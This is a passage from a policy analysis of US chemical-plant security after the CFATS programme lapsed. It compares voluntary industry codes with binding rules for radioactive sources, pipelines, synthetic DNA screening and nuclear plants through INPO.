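Finally, Paul cited the national debt, then about $32 trillion. The sums at stake in CFATS were small by comparison. The administration later proposed cutting the chemical inspectors, other headquarters staff and the voluntary programme, which it estimated would save $40 million and eliminate 178 posts in total.

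### An industry that wanted the rules back

Dow, BASF and the American Chemistry Council (ACC) were among those that supported renewal. In September 2023 nearly 20 organisations wrote to senators asking for it. Even the head of the refiners' association, which usually warns against too much regulation, called CFATS effective, reasonable and cost-effective.

As in 2006, these companies had an interest in a federal law that made their competitors pay for security too and limited the spread of state rules. In January 2024 a Nebraska senator introduced a bill that would have required certain chemical sites in the state to follow the lapsed federal standards, and Greenwood reports that trade groups feared other states would write their own standards.

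So industry support is weak evidence that CFATS reduced risk. CISA made too much of a similar point three months after the lapse, when it declared in an opinion piece that the programme's effectiveness was "not up for debate" and cited the 409 to 1 vote, which shows only that the programme was popular. The ACC argued more convincingly that companies needed information and expertise that only DHS could provide.

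### What the government can no longer see

CISA still has its July 2023 list of high-risk sites but cannot keep it up to date, because a warehouse can now take in a dangerous chemical for the first time without telling CISA. Officials told GAO that they cannot collect the information needed to identify high-risk sites and have no authority to make owners assess their security or fix weaknesses.

Existing protections did not disappear when the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) gives the example of a site's perimeter. The owner may leave the barriers, lights and cameras in place, but people still have to watch the cameras and respond to alarms, and the owner can now decide that this costs too much. Security could therefore get worse even if Paul's prediction about fences came true.

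CISA estimated how many people went unchecked after the lapse. It had been checking about 300 names a day against the watchlist, or 9,000 a month, and it multiplied that rate by the time since July. Murray put the total at 36,000 after four months in her post and at 54,000 after six months in her briefing to trade groups. CISA did not know how many people had been given access.

The estimates of new sites are even rougher. Murray estimated that at least 200 sites had newly acquired dangerous chemicals in the first four months, while a later CISA appeal in HSToday put the minimum at 180 for what it also called the past four months. Both articles urged Congress to renew the programme. The estimates are reasonable guesses about how much checking stopped, but they don't show that any particular site became less secure.

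### From 214 staff to 52

For about a year and a half after the lapse, the government still had staff to help chemical companies because Congress kept funding the programme, although CISA had no authority to run it. The staff moved to other chemical security work, much of it for ChemLock, a free voluntary programme that CISA had started as a pilot in 2021 and expanded after the lapse. Any site with dangerous chemicals could ask for an on-site assessment, training or a practice exercise. Murray, who ran the work, wrote that ChemLock was "in no way a replacement for CFATS".

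CISA then lost most of the staff in the two divisions that did most of its chemical security work. GAO found that the divisions had 214 active staff at the end of September 2024 and 52 a year later. The division responsible for intelligence analysis and coordination fell from 143 to 24, and the one that assessed sites fell from 71 to 28. The number of authorised posts fell only from 224 to 207. The government had been shrinking its workforce through schemes such as deferred resignation, and GAO did not count employees who were on leave before their departure.

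CISA cut most on-site ChemLock assessments and stopped sending inspectors to advise individual sites. It also reduced its help with cyber attacks and paused coordination with local and international partners, but kept some training and its online guidance. The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have eliminated ChemLock, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), but DHS was still offering the programme that August.

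Company representatives told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One described an illegal campfire that had spread to a site's perimeter fence. The company's contact at CISA had brought in the police, the fire department, a hazardous materials team, social services and the railway that owned the land next door. The company said it would not have known how to arrange this itself.

CISA's planning also stalled. In February 2025, the agency finished a draft assessment of risks to the chemical sector, but it put the draft on hold while the administration reviewed the policy that had called for the assessment. The last completed assessment dates from 2015.

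Ending the on-site visits did not require a vote in Congress, so a voluntary system can lose its government support even more quietly than a mandate can lapse.

### Why a private code cannot check the watchlist

CISA officials and all the industry representatives whom GAO interviewed said the end of watchlist checks was the most serious loss for owners of high-risk sites. Companies can still run criminal and credit checks, but they cannot search the watchlist themselves, a task DHS calls inherently governmental. An industry association cannot give its members access to the list, however strict its code is.

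CISA began the checks in December 2015 at the riskiest sites and extended them to all high-risk sites from July 2019. A company could send workers' names directly to CISA or rely on a credential from another federal programme that had already vetted them, for example by electronically scanning a transport worker's federal identity card. A guard could also check a badge by eye, but this was less secure because a badge can be forged, expired or revoked.

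CISA also checked names against the watchlist repeatedly, so it could find an employee whom the government added to the list years after the company hired them. When the programme stopped, companies lost this screening for current staff as well as new hires.

DHS says it vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist. The programme cost CISA about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or $4 million in all.

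- $4 million ÷ 500,000 people = $8 a person
- $4 million ÷ 13 matches = about $308,000 a match

The cost per person could be lower, because GAO's figure of 500,000 is the number of people being vetted when the programme ended, and more may have been vetted over the years. The calculation also leaves out what companies spent collecting and submitting names, and what the government spends on the watchlist.

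A match does not show that the check prevented an attack. The government puts people on the list because it has linked them to terrorism, but neither GAO nor DHS says whether any of the 13 intended to harm a chemical plant or what happened to them afterwards. An attacker who is not on the list would also pass the check. But the checks may have deterred some people from applying for a job, and those people would not appear among the matches.

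The programme cost so little that it would not have needed to stop many attacks to be worthwhile. If a successful attack caused a hypothetical $1 billion of harm, a 0.4 percent chance of preventing one over the eight years would have justified the $4 million. Nobody knows whether the real chance was higher or lower.

Murray's statement that CISA would "likely" have found a watchlisted person in the first four months after the lapse is defensible, but only just. At 13 matches per 500,000 people, checking 36,000 names would produce slightly less than one match on average, with about a 60 percent chance of at least one. Spreading the 13 matches evenly over the programme's life gives a chance of just over 40 percent, though this probably understates the later rate, since the checks covered fewer sites at first.

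### Why DHS refused to offer voluntary checks

In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA find and set up a way for chemical companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily, and ask Congress for new authority if necessary. DHS rejected the recommendation, saying that collecting sensitive personal information on a voluntary basis would raise significant legal, privacy, compliance and resource problems, including how to protect the data and how to give people "appropriate redress".

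Redress is a serious concern because a worker who shares a name with someone on the list, or whom the government has listed by mistake, could lose a job and needs a way to challenge the result. CISA officials also raised a practical difficulty. CFATS had limited the checks to about 3,200 sites, but a voluntary programme could attract many more, and the number could keep changing.

GAO accepted that these problems were real but thought CISA could manage them, for instance by limiting the size of the programme. CISA had already handled the same kind of personal data for years. Its officials had also told GAO that the lack of vetting posed a significant risk. In May 2026 they were still exploring whether the agency's existing authority would allow it to help.

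The rest of DHS's answer is harder to defend. DHS said its existing work, including ChemLock, met the intent of the recommendation, and it asked GAO to record the recommendation as implemented. ChemLock can train an owner to notice a suspicious employee, but it cannot identify who is on the watchlist, and CISA had already cut most of its on-site assessments. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

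Voluntary vetting would only partly replace the mandate that Congress let expire, because careful owners would probably use it but careless ones could decline. Industry associations could still require their members to take part, which their own codes have never been able to do.

### A poor natural experiment

The lapse ended the mandate for 3,200 sites overnight. Inspectors also stopped visiting, so they could not count how many owners let their security decline. If the visits had continued, the lapse could have served as a natural experiment, meaning a change that lets researchers compare results as if they had arranged a test themselves.

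But the inspections ended with the mandate. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed how losing CFATS had affected the sector's security. It could no longer collect new inspection data, and it had not kept the old data in a form that GAO could rely on. Researchers therefore lack both a baseline and later data to compare with it.

GAO's interviews cannot fill that gap. GAO spoke to the industry's coordinating council, three associations and six companies, and it says that the interviews with the associations and companies do not represent the industry as a whole. It chose companies that were willing to talk, some of them because they were near its staff or because CISA had recommended them. All three associations had campaigned for renewal. The interviewees' accounts are good evidence of lost services and contacts, which they experienced directly, but much weaker evidence about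 security at companies that welcomed the end of inspections.

The staff cuts of 2025 make the comparison even harder, because any decline since then could come from the end of the mandate, the loss of federal advice, or both.

Researchers could partly compare inland chemical plants with waterside ones, which the Coast Guard still regulates under a separate law. They would also need recent findings from the inland plants, which they can now enter only with the owners' permission.

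## Does the pattern hold for radioactive sources, pipelines and synthetic DNA?

The pattern seen in the chemical industry holds in part. There, a voluntary code reached few of the dangerous sites. The federal mandate that followed reached most of them, but it took about a decade to work properly and then expired. Suppliers of synthetic DNA have repeated much of that history. Pipeline operators went from voluntary guidelines to binding orders in three weeks, because their regulator had held the power to issue such orders for almost 20 years. Hospitals with radioactive sources have had a binding rule and a voluntary programme at the same time, and the voluntary programme was more specific.

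### Radioactive sources: a rule and an offer

Hospitals use strongly radioactive materials to treat cancer and irradiate blood, and industrial firms use them to inspect welds. The material is usually sealed in a metal capsule called a source. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2014) says sources need guarding because a terrorist could use the contents to build a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

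Anyone in the United States who holds a high-risk radioactive source must have a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over licensing by agreement with it. The NRC's security rule, Part 37 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has bound the commission's own licensees since March 2014. It applies above a radioactivity threshold that varies by material. Owners must check the background of anyone with unescorted access to the source, control and monitor the area, and arrange with local police how to respond to an intruder. Inspectors visit, and the regulator can fine an owner or withdraw the licence.

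The rule is better than CFATS, the former chemical mandate, at identifying owners. CFATS relied on owners to report chemicals they already held. A hospital has to apply for a licence before it can buy a radioactive source, so the regulator should know about every legal owner.

In 2012, GAO examined the security controls that Part 37 later replaced. Its main criticism was that they did not prescribe the specific steps a hospital had to take. GAO found that hospitals had carried out the controls in various ways, which could leave some more vulnerable than others. Some federal and state inspectors also told GAO that they were not sufficiently trained to judge the results.

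Part 37 made the security controls for radioactive sources permanent but kept their general approach, which leaves the method to owners. This is hard for hospitals, whose staff know medicine better than security, and for inspectors, who have to decide whether the measures are good enough. CFATS also left the method to owners, but DHS had to approve each high-risk site's plan.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, ran a voluntary programme that installed security equipment in hospitals, such as cameras, stronger doors, motion detectors and remote monitoring. By March 2012, according to GAO, it had spent $105 million to complete upgrades at 321 of the 1,503 hospitals and medical facilities it had identified as having high-risk sources. That is 21 percent of the sites, at an average of about $327,000 per upgraded site.

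The trade article *GAO finds serious faults with radiological security* reports that only 14 facilities had declined upgrades, though four were in large urban areas. For every facility that refused, 23 had accepted and received them. The programme's slow pace left far more hospitals without upgrades than refusals did. NNSA did not expect to finish until 2025, which implies about 90 hospitals a year. The agency concentrated on states with large amounts of radioactive material, and GAO found that some states with many hospitals had received few or no upgrades.

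The low refusal rate is not surprising, because a free upgrade benefits owners and they need no threat of a fine to accept it. The chemical industry's code never had such a subsidy, and the federal ChemLock programme offered owners advice and training but no equipment.

However, GAO listed three limits on the NNSA's subsidy programme, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Weak security around dirty-bomb materials*. Participation was voluntary, hospitals had to maintain the equipment themselves once the three-to-five-year warranty ran out, and the programme did not require them to keep it working. A hospital could therefore accept a free alarm system in 2012 and let it fall into disrepair by 2017 without breaking any promise to NNSA, although the NRC's more general rule would still apply.

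In 2018 Congress backed a more lasting solution. It set a goal of replacing the country's caesium blood irradiators by the end of 2027, through a voluntary programme that helps hospitals buy machines without a radioactive source. Once a source has been replaced, it no longer needs a guard or a maintenance contract, just as a company doesn't need to fence off a chemical it has stopped storing.

GAO has also tested the licensing system covertly. In the tests it reported in 2016, one of three attempts to obtain a licence succeeded, when all three should have failed. Three attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but even one failure matters because every other part of the NRC's system depends on the right people having been licensed.

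The international rules on radioactive sources are voluntary. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a United Nations body, adopted a code of conduct in 2003 that asks governments to license owners, keep a national register of the most dangerous sources and control exports. More than 130 governments have written to the agency to say they will follow it. The code has no compulsory inspections and no penalties, so by the tests of verification and consequence it is as weak as the Chlorine Institute's pledge. But its purpose is to persuade governments to pass binding laws of their own, which they can enforce even though the code is voluntary.

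### Pipelines: guidelines until the attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for the security of US pipelines. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines, and its staff reviewed an operator's security only if the operator agreed.

GAO reported in December 2018 that the guidelines did not define clearly enough which facilities were critical. Operators were supposed to identify their own, and the operators of at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems that TSA considered riskiest had reported none. Some of them may have been right. But the guidelines recommended extra protection only for critical facilities, so an operator that identified none had little more to do. GAO also found that TSA's pipeline branch had fallen from 14 staff to one in 2014, before growing again. The staff who made the voluntary system work could be lost without any change in the law, as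 CISA's chemical advisers were after 2024.

On 7 May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The company shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, for five days. TSA issued its first binding directive on pipelines later that month.

The directive required fairly little of operators. They had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator the government could reach at any time, and compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines. A second directive, in July 2021, ordered specific technical measures by set dates. Operators complained that TSA had barely consulted them, that the deadlines were too short, and that some measures suited office computers better than the equipment that runs a pipeline.

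TSA gave way on several of these points in 2022. It extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours and rewrote the July directive around the results operators had to achieve. Each operator now had to write a plan, get TSA's approval and test whether its measures worked. Within 14 months, TSA had moved from a prescriptive rule to roughly the CFATS model of performance standards and approved plans. This is some evidence that prescriptive rules fit badly where sites differ a lot, but it would also be expected if regulated companies generally push for performance standards and get them.

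TSA could act quickly because Congress had passed a law in November 2001 that gave it emergency powers. In its supporting statement for a later rule, TSA (2024) says it used those powers to issue the directives without the usual public notice and comment. The EPA and OSHA had no such power over water plants and fertiliser dealers, and their attempts to impose new duties by memorandum failed.

The same fact counts against TSA's earlier record. TSA could have issued binding orders to pipeline operators at any time in the two decades before the Colonial attack, a power that the DHS officials responsible for chemical plants lacked before 2007. GAO told TSA in 2018 that the voluntary programme had significant weaknesses, but TSA did not use its power until after the attack.

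Emergency directives are also temporary, and TSA has to keep renewing them. GAO reported that by late 2024 TSA had issued, revised and extended five directives across pipelines, freight rail and passenger rail. That November, TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* proposed to replace them with a permanent regulation, which would also require some bus companies to report cyber incidents. Companies worried about how the government would handle their sensitive information, and a TSA official told Livesay (*TSA official*, 2024) that those worries had played a key role in shaping what operators would have to submit. In the early 2000s, chemical companies had given a similar reason for avoiding DHS's voluntary risk assessment.

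TSA does not appear to have finalized its permanent pipeline rule by late 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes the rule as a proposal, while the Coast Guard had already issued a final cyber rule for the marine transportation system under the maritime security law. More than five years after the attack, pipeline operators' binding duties therefore still depended on TSA regularly renewing them.

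The directives also cover only cyber security, because criminals had attacked Colonial through its computers. Measures against physical attack, such as fences and guards, stayed under the voluntary guidelines. CFATS covered both physical and cyber security, perhaps because Congress had written it with a wide range of possible attacks in mind.

### Synthetic DNA: strict rules for pathogens, a code for orders

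Laboratories can order custom DNA online by uploading a genetic sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and posts it. Almost all of these orders serve ordinary research, but someone could order a dangerous pathogen's genetic material. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the point where a digital sequence becomes physical material, and therefore as the best place to intercept misuse.

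US law is strict about the pathogens themselves. Since 2002, laboratories holding a listed pathogen or toxin have had to register with the federal government. Everyone with access must pass an FBI check, the government inspects the laboratories, and violations can lead to fines or prison. Only a government can run some of these checks, as with the terrorist watchlist in the chemical industry. But the law mainly governs possession of listed pathogens, and it left oversight of most of the trade in synthetic DNA to the suppliers.

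Suppliers of synthetic DNA wrote their own code. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on a common screening protocol, according to the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026). Members compare each order with a shared database of regulated pathogens. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) explains that they supply genes from those pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories that do legitimate research.

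The consortium now has 36 members, which together account for about 80 percent of the global market but a much smaller share of suppliers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide. The consortium's members make up at most about 5 percent of that total, since some may only make the machines that produce DNA. Similarly, members of the American Chemistry Council (ACC) made nearly 90 percent of US basic industrial chemicals but accounted for only 7 percent of hazardous sites.

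Zakaria and colleagues add that only 69 of the 700 suppliers, about one in ten, have screening that outsiders can identify from public information. Others may screen without advertising it, so the true share is probably higher. But market share is a poor measure of protection, because ordinary customers choose a supplier on price and quality, while a malicious customer would prefer one that does not screen.

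The same problem makes free riding worse than it was in the chemical industry. A supplier that does not screen saves money, delivers faster and may attract customers whose orders other suppliers would delay. A well-guarded chemical plant still protects its own neighbours from an attack when a plant 50 miles away neglects its fence, but refusing a dangerous DNA order protects nobody if another supplier fills it.

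Verification of the code has also been weak. Members attest that they screen, and *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger biosecurity, describes the older US arrangements as a patchwork of self-attestation. Zakaria and colleagues report that in one outside test, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, filled orders that should have raised an alarm.

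By subtraction, 24 of the 25 non-members in the test also failed. That is 96 percent, compared with 92 percent of members, a difference of a single company. This suggests that membership in itself gave little extra protection against a capable buyer, which is consistent with the studies that found no clear benefit from belonging to Responsible Care. The test probed a known limitation of the screening methods then in use, so a member could probably fail it while following the protocol correctly. The result does not show that screening is useless against a cruder attempt.

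### From guidance to a condition of funding

US government policy on screening synthetic DNA began as advice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces its origins to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and in 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance for suppliers as a voluntary "best practice". The department did not update it until 2023.

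On 29 April 2024 the White House science office went further with a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money. Laboratories that received life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The first requirements were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, a stricter stage, which would have applied to much shorter sequences, was planned for 13 October 2026.

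The change of president disrupted both dates. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first requirements were due to begin, President Trump signed an executive order that required the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order called for stronger enforcement and a way to extend screening beyond federally funded research, so it did not reject the policy's aim. It also required the office to replace a separate policy on risky pathogen research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that this policy had been due to take effect on 6 May and that institutions had already prepared for it.

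The replacement for the screening framework came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. For a year and a half, laboratories and suppliers had known that the rules would change but not what the new ones would require. Unlike the lapse of CFATS, this interruption did not involve Congress, and the government always intended to issue stronger rules. But it shows how easily a new administration can suspend a duty that rests on executive policy, even when it agrees with the duty's purpose.

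### What the November 2026 policy requires

Under the new policy, recipients of federal life-science funding and their subcontractors may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. According to NTI, a certified supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

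Verification is much stronger than under the industry's code. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and send its own test orders to suppliers. Unlike the ACC's original verifiers, it will check that the screening systems catch what they are meant to catch.

The consequences fall on the buyer. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The *F* in the penalty calculation is now very large for a university that depends on federal grants, but zero for a private company that takes no federal money.

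That makes the policy an unusual mixture of code and mandate. A laboratory can escape the rules by giving up its grants, much as a company can escape a trade association's code by leaving the association. Some chemical companies did quit the ACC because Responsible Care cost too much, but few universities could afford to do without federal research money.

The main gap is laboratories without federal funding. *A risk-based framework* estimates that they do about 25 percent of US research on human pathogens. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may screen all their orders, since running two systems is awkward, but the policy doesn't require it. Suppliers with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. Agencies are supposed to implement the policy in a way that "encourages" screening of all orders, but NTI calls this an aspiration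 with no enforcement.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily article based on reporting by Science, describes other experts' concerns about the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange these machines, but they do not have to. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to screening that somebody checks, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work it must do in the 340 days before the policy takes full effect.

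His doubt is reasonable. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and the early years of CFATS show the risk of an agency taking on a large verification task before it is ready. NIST's job is easier in one respect, because it has to test a limited number of screening systems and suppliers, whereas DHS had to approve a different plan for each of several thousand sites.

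### The law in late 2026

In late 2026, no US statute required every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union had such a law in force when Mehta and Hopkins reviewed the subject that October.

| Place | Measure | Status | Whom it binds, or would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy, November 2026 | In force by stages until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
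| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Bills before Congress | DNA suppliers |
| California | Gene synthesis statute, 2022 | In effect | The state's public university systems |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Published | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, December 2025 | Proposal; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that sell or make synthetic DNA in the EU |
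| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled in parliament | DNA suppliers |

The European proposal would go furthest. It would require member states to audit suppliers according to risk, and a supplier that broke the rules could be fined up to 5 percent of its annual global revenue. But this maximum is only a draft figure, and regulators may rarely use such a power, just as DHS rarely did under CFATS.

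US Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicySoup's bill tracker entry *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that a House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the legislation, since unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress.

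The bills have plenty of support. In June 2026 researchers, technologists and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening. Large US suppliers also want a law, and two of the best known, Twist and Ginkgo, have endorsed bills. Like the ACC in 2006, they would gain from a law that made their competitors bear the same costs. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour legislation, warn that larger companies can afford compliance more easily and might gain from rules that keep smaller rivals out. This was also one of Rand Paul's complaints about CFATS.

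A US law could also affect suppliers abroad, because American buyers account for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases and any foreign supplier that wanted their business would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think this could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Their estimate assumes that foreign suppliers would also screen some orders that never enter the United States. Many probably would, for convenience, but suppliers with no American customers could carry on as before.

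### Where the chemical case is a good guide, and where it isn't

The chemical case is the best guide to DNA synthesis. In both industries, the leading companies wrote a code before the government acted, and the code covered most of the trade but only a small share of the places where something could go wrong. Members had to compete against companies that avoided the cost, and they eventually asked for a law. Radioactive sources and pipelines had no comparable voluntary program run by industry, because the NRC licensed every legal owner of radioactive sources from the start and the voluntary pipeline guidelines came from a government agency.

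All three cases suggest that a country can combine voluntary and mandatory rules. Hospitals had a general legal duty and a voluntary programme that paid for specific equipment, and the combination was probably better than either alone. Chemical sites owned by ACC members were also subject to both the ACC's Security Code and CFATS while CFATS was in force, but nobody gave them free security equipment such as cameras. The NNSA programme suggests that paying for equipment can lead both careful and indifferent owners to improve their security, though the improvement may not last after the warranty expires.

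The cases also differ in what could end the binding rules. Unlike CFATS, the NRC's security rule has no end date. TSA's pipeline directives would end if the agency stopped renewing them, and a future president could revise the DNA screening policy without asking Congress. CFATS supporters could campaign for a vote in Congress, an option that supporters of pipeline security or DNA screening might not have.

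Researchers can test some of these controls directly instead of waiting for rare attacks. They can apply for a licence that the regulator ought to refuse, or place an order that a supplier ought to question. Such tests found failures in one of three attempts for radioactive licences, which are governed by a statutory mandate, and in 36 of 38 for DNA orders, which are covered by a voluntary code. The tests used different methods on very different targets, so these rates don't show how much better mandates work. But both tests revealed weaknesses that the official paperwork had not, and NIST's planned test orders would make such checks a routine part of DNA screening.

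## Under what conditions does a voluntary code hold?

A voluntary code works best when it has few members, each member can be harmed by the others' failures, competent inspectors check them all, and a regulator can step in. US nuclear power plants meet those conditions. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is the strongest example of self-regulation in a hazardous industry, although it deals with safety rather than security. The chemical industry had far more sites, most of them outside its code, and much weaker inspection.

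### The usual claims for voluntary codes

*Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), a study of Responsible Care in Australia and the United States, lists supporters' claims that self-regulation is quick, flexible and cheap, and that people who know the industry write and police the standards. Supporters often add that companies speak more frankly to an adviser who cannot punish them.

An industry can adopt a voluntary code faster than a legislature can pass a law, but it may not be able to act any faster than a regulator that already has the necessary authority. The American Chemistry Council (ACC) had a chemical security code more than four years before Congress passed a law on the subject. But the Transportation Security Administration, which already had emergency powers, issued binding pipeline rules within weeks of the Colonial attack.

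The industry's technical knowledge is a better argument for a voluntary code. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. One reason was that no government agency could match the industry's expertise, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But a code benefits from that expertise only if the experts do the checking. Under the ACC's original code, a company could ask a local police officer to confirm that its cameras were in place. Government inspectors also notice things that experts on site miss. A staff member at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," and described some of it as significant for safety.

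Flexibility matters most where sites differ. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) gives the example of research laboratories, whose wastes differ with every experiment and would be very hard to regulate with a single technical standard. But a law can be flexible too. CFATS, the former federal chemical mandate, let owners choose their own methods.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, described a cost of government inspection in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the transcript of a conference panel. When he worked for a nuclear utility, it was planning nearly $1 million of work to answer inspectors' questions, although the inspectors had found no violation. He thought the money would have been better spent on reliable equipment. He may be right, but INPO also expects its members to address every weakness it identifies, so a voluntary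 body can be just as demanding.

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). By INPO's own account in NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), it has 22 full members, including every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States. Their dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million a year.

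Inspectors visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review and a smaller visit. A full review usually has 18 to 25 experts, some of them on loan from other plants. They watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and examine areas such as maintenance, engineering and fire protection. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These people know where problems tend to go unnoticed, and they take what they learn back to their own plants.

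The team gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and reports it to the utility's chief executive at a closing meeting, so a plant manager cannot hide a bad result. INPO keeps each plant's detailed results confidential, but a company that refuses to cooperate may have to appear before INPO's board, which consists mostly of chief executives from other utilities.

A poor result can also cost money, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, and the results affect what members pay. Senator Rand Paul argued that insurers would make chemical companies protect their plants. His argument is more convincing for nuclear plants, because this insurer receives an expert report on every plant it covers.

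The NRC backs up this system with its power to fine a utility or suspend its licence. It checks whether plants comply with federal rules, while INPO measures them against a higher standard that it calls excellence. A utility that ignored INPO would still have to satisfy the NRC. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility first, then makes sure the NRC learns of it if the utility has not reported it.

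INPO can therefore embarrass a manager, raise a company's insurance costs and bring a violation to the regulator's attention. Yet it says its inspections depend on frank conversations with plant staff, which confidentiality makes possible. Members may not pass its reports to outsiders and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. This suggests that candour depends more on who else will see the information than on whether an adviser has any power.

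That secrecy prevents the public from checking whether INPO's scores are fair or strict. According to Gunningham, critics of self-regulation complain that its punishments are "secret and mild". INPO's are certainly secret. INPO can suspend a member under its rules, but the past cases it describes ended with talks between chief executives, an approach to the company's directors, or an appearance before INPO's board.

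| Test | INPO | ACC Security Code, as adopted in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every company licensed to run or build a US commercial reactor | About 7 percent of sites under the EPA's accident-prevention rules |
| Content | Detailed standards above the legal minimum | Assess, plan and improve, with no minimum for every site |
| Verification | Expert visits about every two years, with data reviews in between | One visit by a verifier the company chose |
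| Consequence | Pressure from chief executives, higher insurance costs, possible suspension | Possible expulsion |

### Did INPO make plants safer?

US nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1979. INPO reports that the typical plant is now available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, goes further in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, claiming that every INPO and NRC performance indicator improved over 20 years and that risk at a range of representative plants fell to between a third and a seventh of its earlier level.

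This evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but they can't do that for INPO because every operator belongs to it. The NRC also changed its methods over the same period, and the lobby group partly credits those changes. Utilities had a financial reason to improve as well, since a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown.

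Evidence about particular problems is more useful. INPO noticed in 2016 that control-room operators were making more basic errors. It made more than 20 visits to the plants responsible over the next two years, and says performance then improved and stayed better. But INPO steps in when the numbers look unusually bad, and some bad years would be followed by better ones anyway.

The history of main generators, the machines that produce a plant's electricity, is a little more persuasive. Failures that stopped or delayed production doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began special visits in 2004, suspended them once performance had improved, and resumed its monitoring in 2016 after problems with some generator systems increased. This pattern is consistent with the visits having helped, though the later problems may have had other causes.

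Michael King, a senior NRC official, gave some support from outside the industry at the 2026 conference, saying that INPO had at times spotted performance trends before the NRC did, at plants that met all the federal requirements. So INPO probably adds something to government inspection, but nobody has tested how plants would perform with INPO alone.

### Few members and a shared fate

The oil spill commission thought utilities had created INPO out of self-interest. World Nuclear News quotes the commission's conclusion that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members." A serious accident at one reactor could lead the government to restrict all of them, so even a well-run utility has a strong reason to care how badly others are run.

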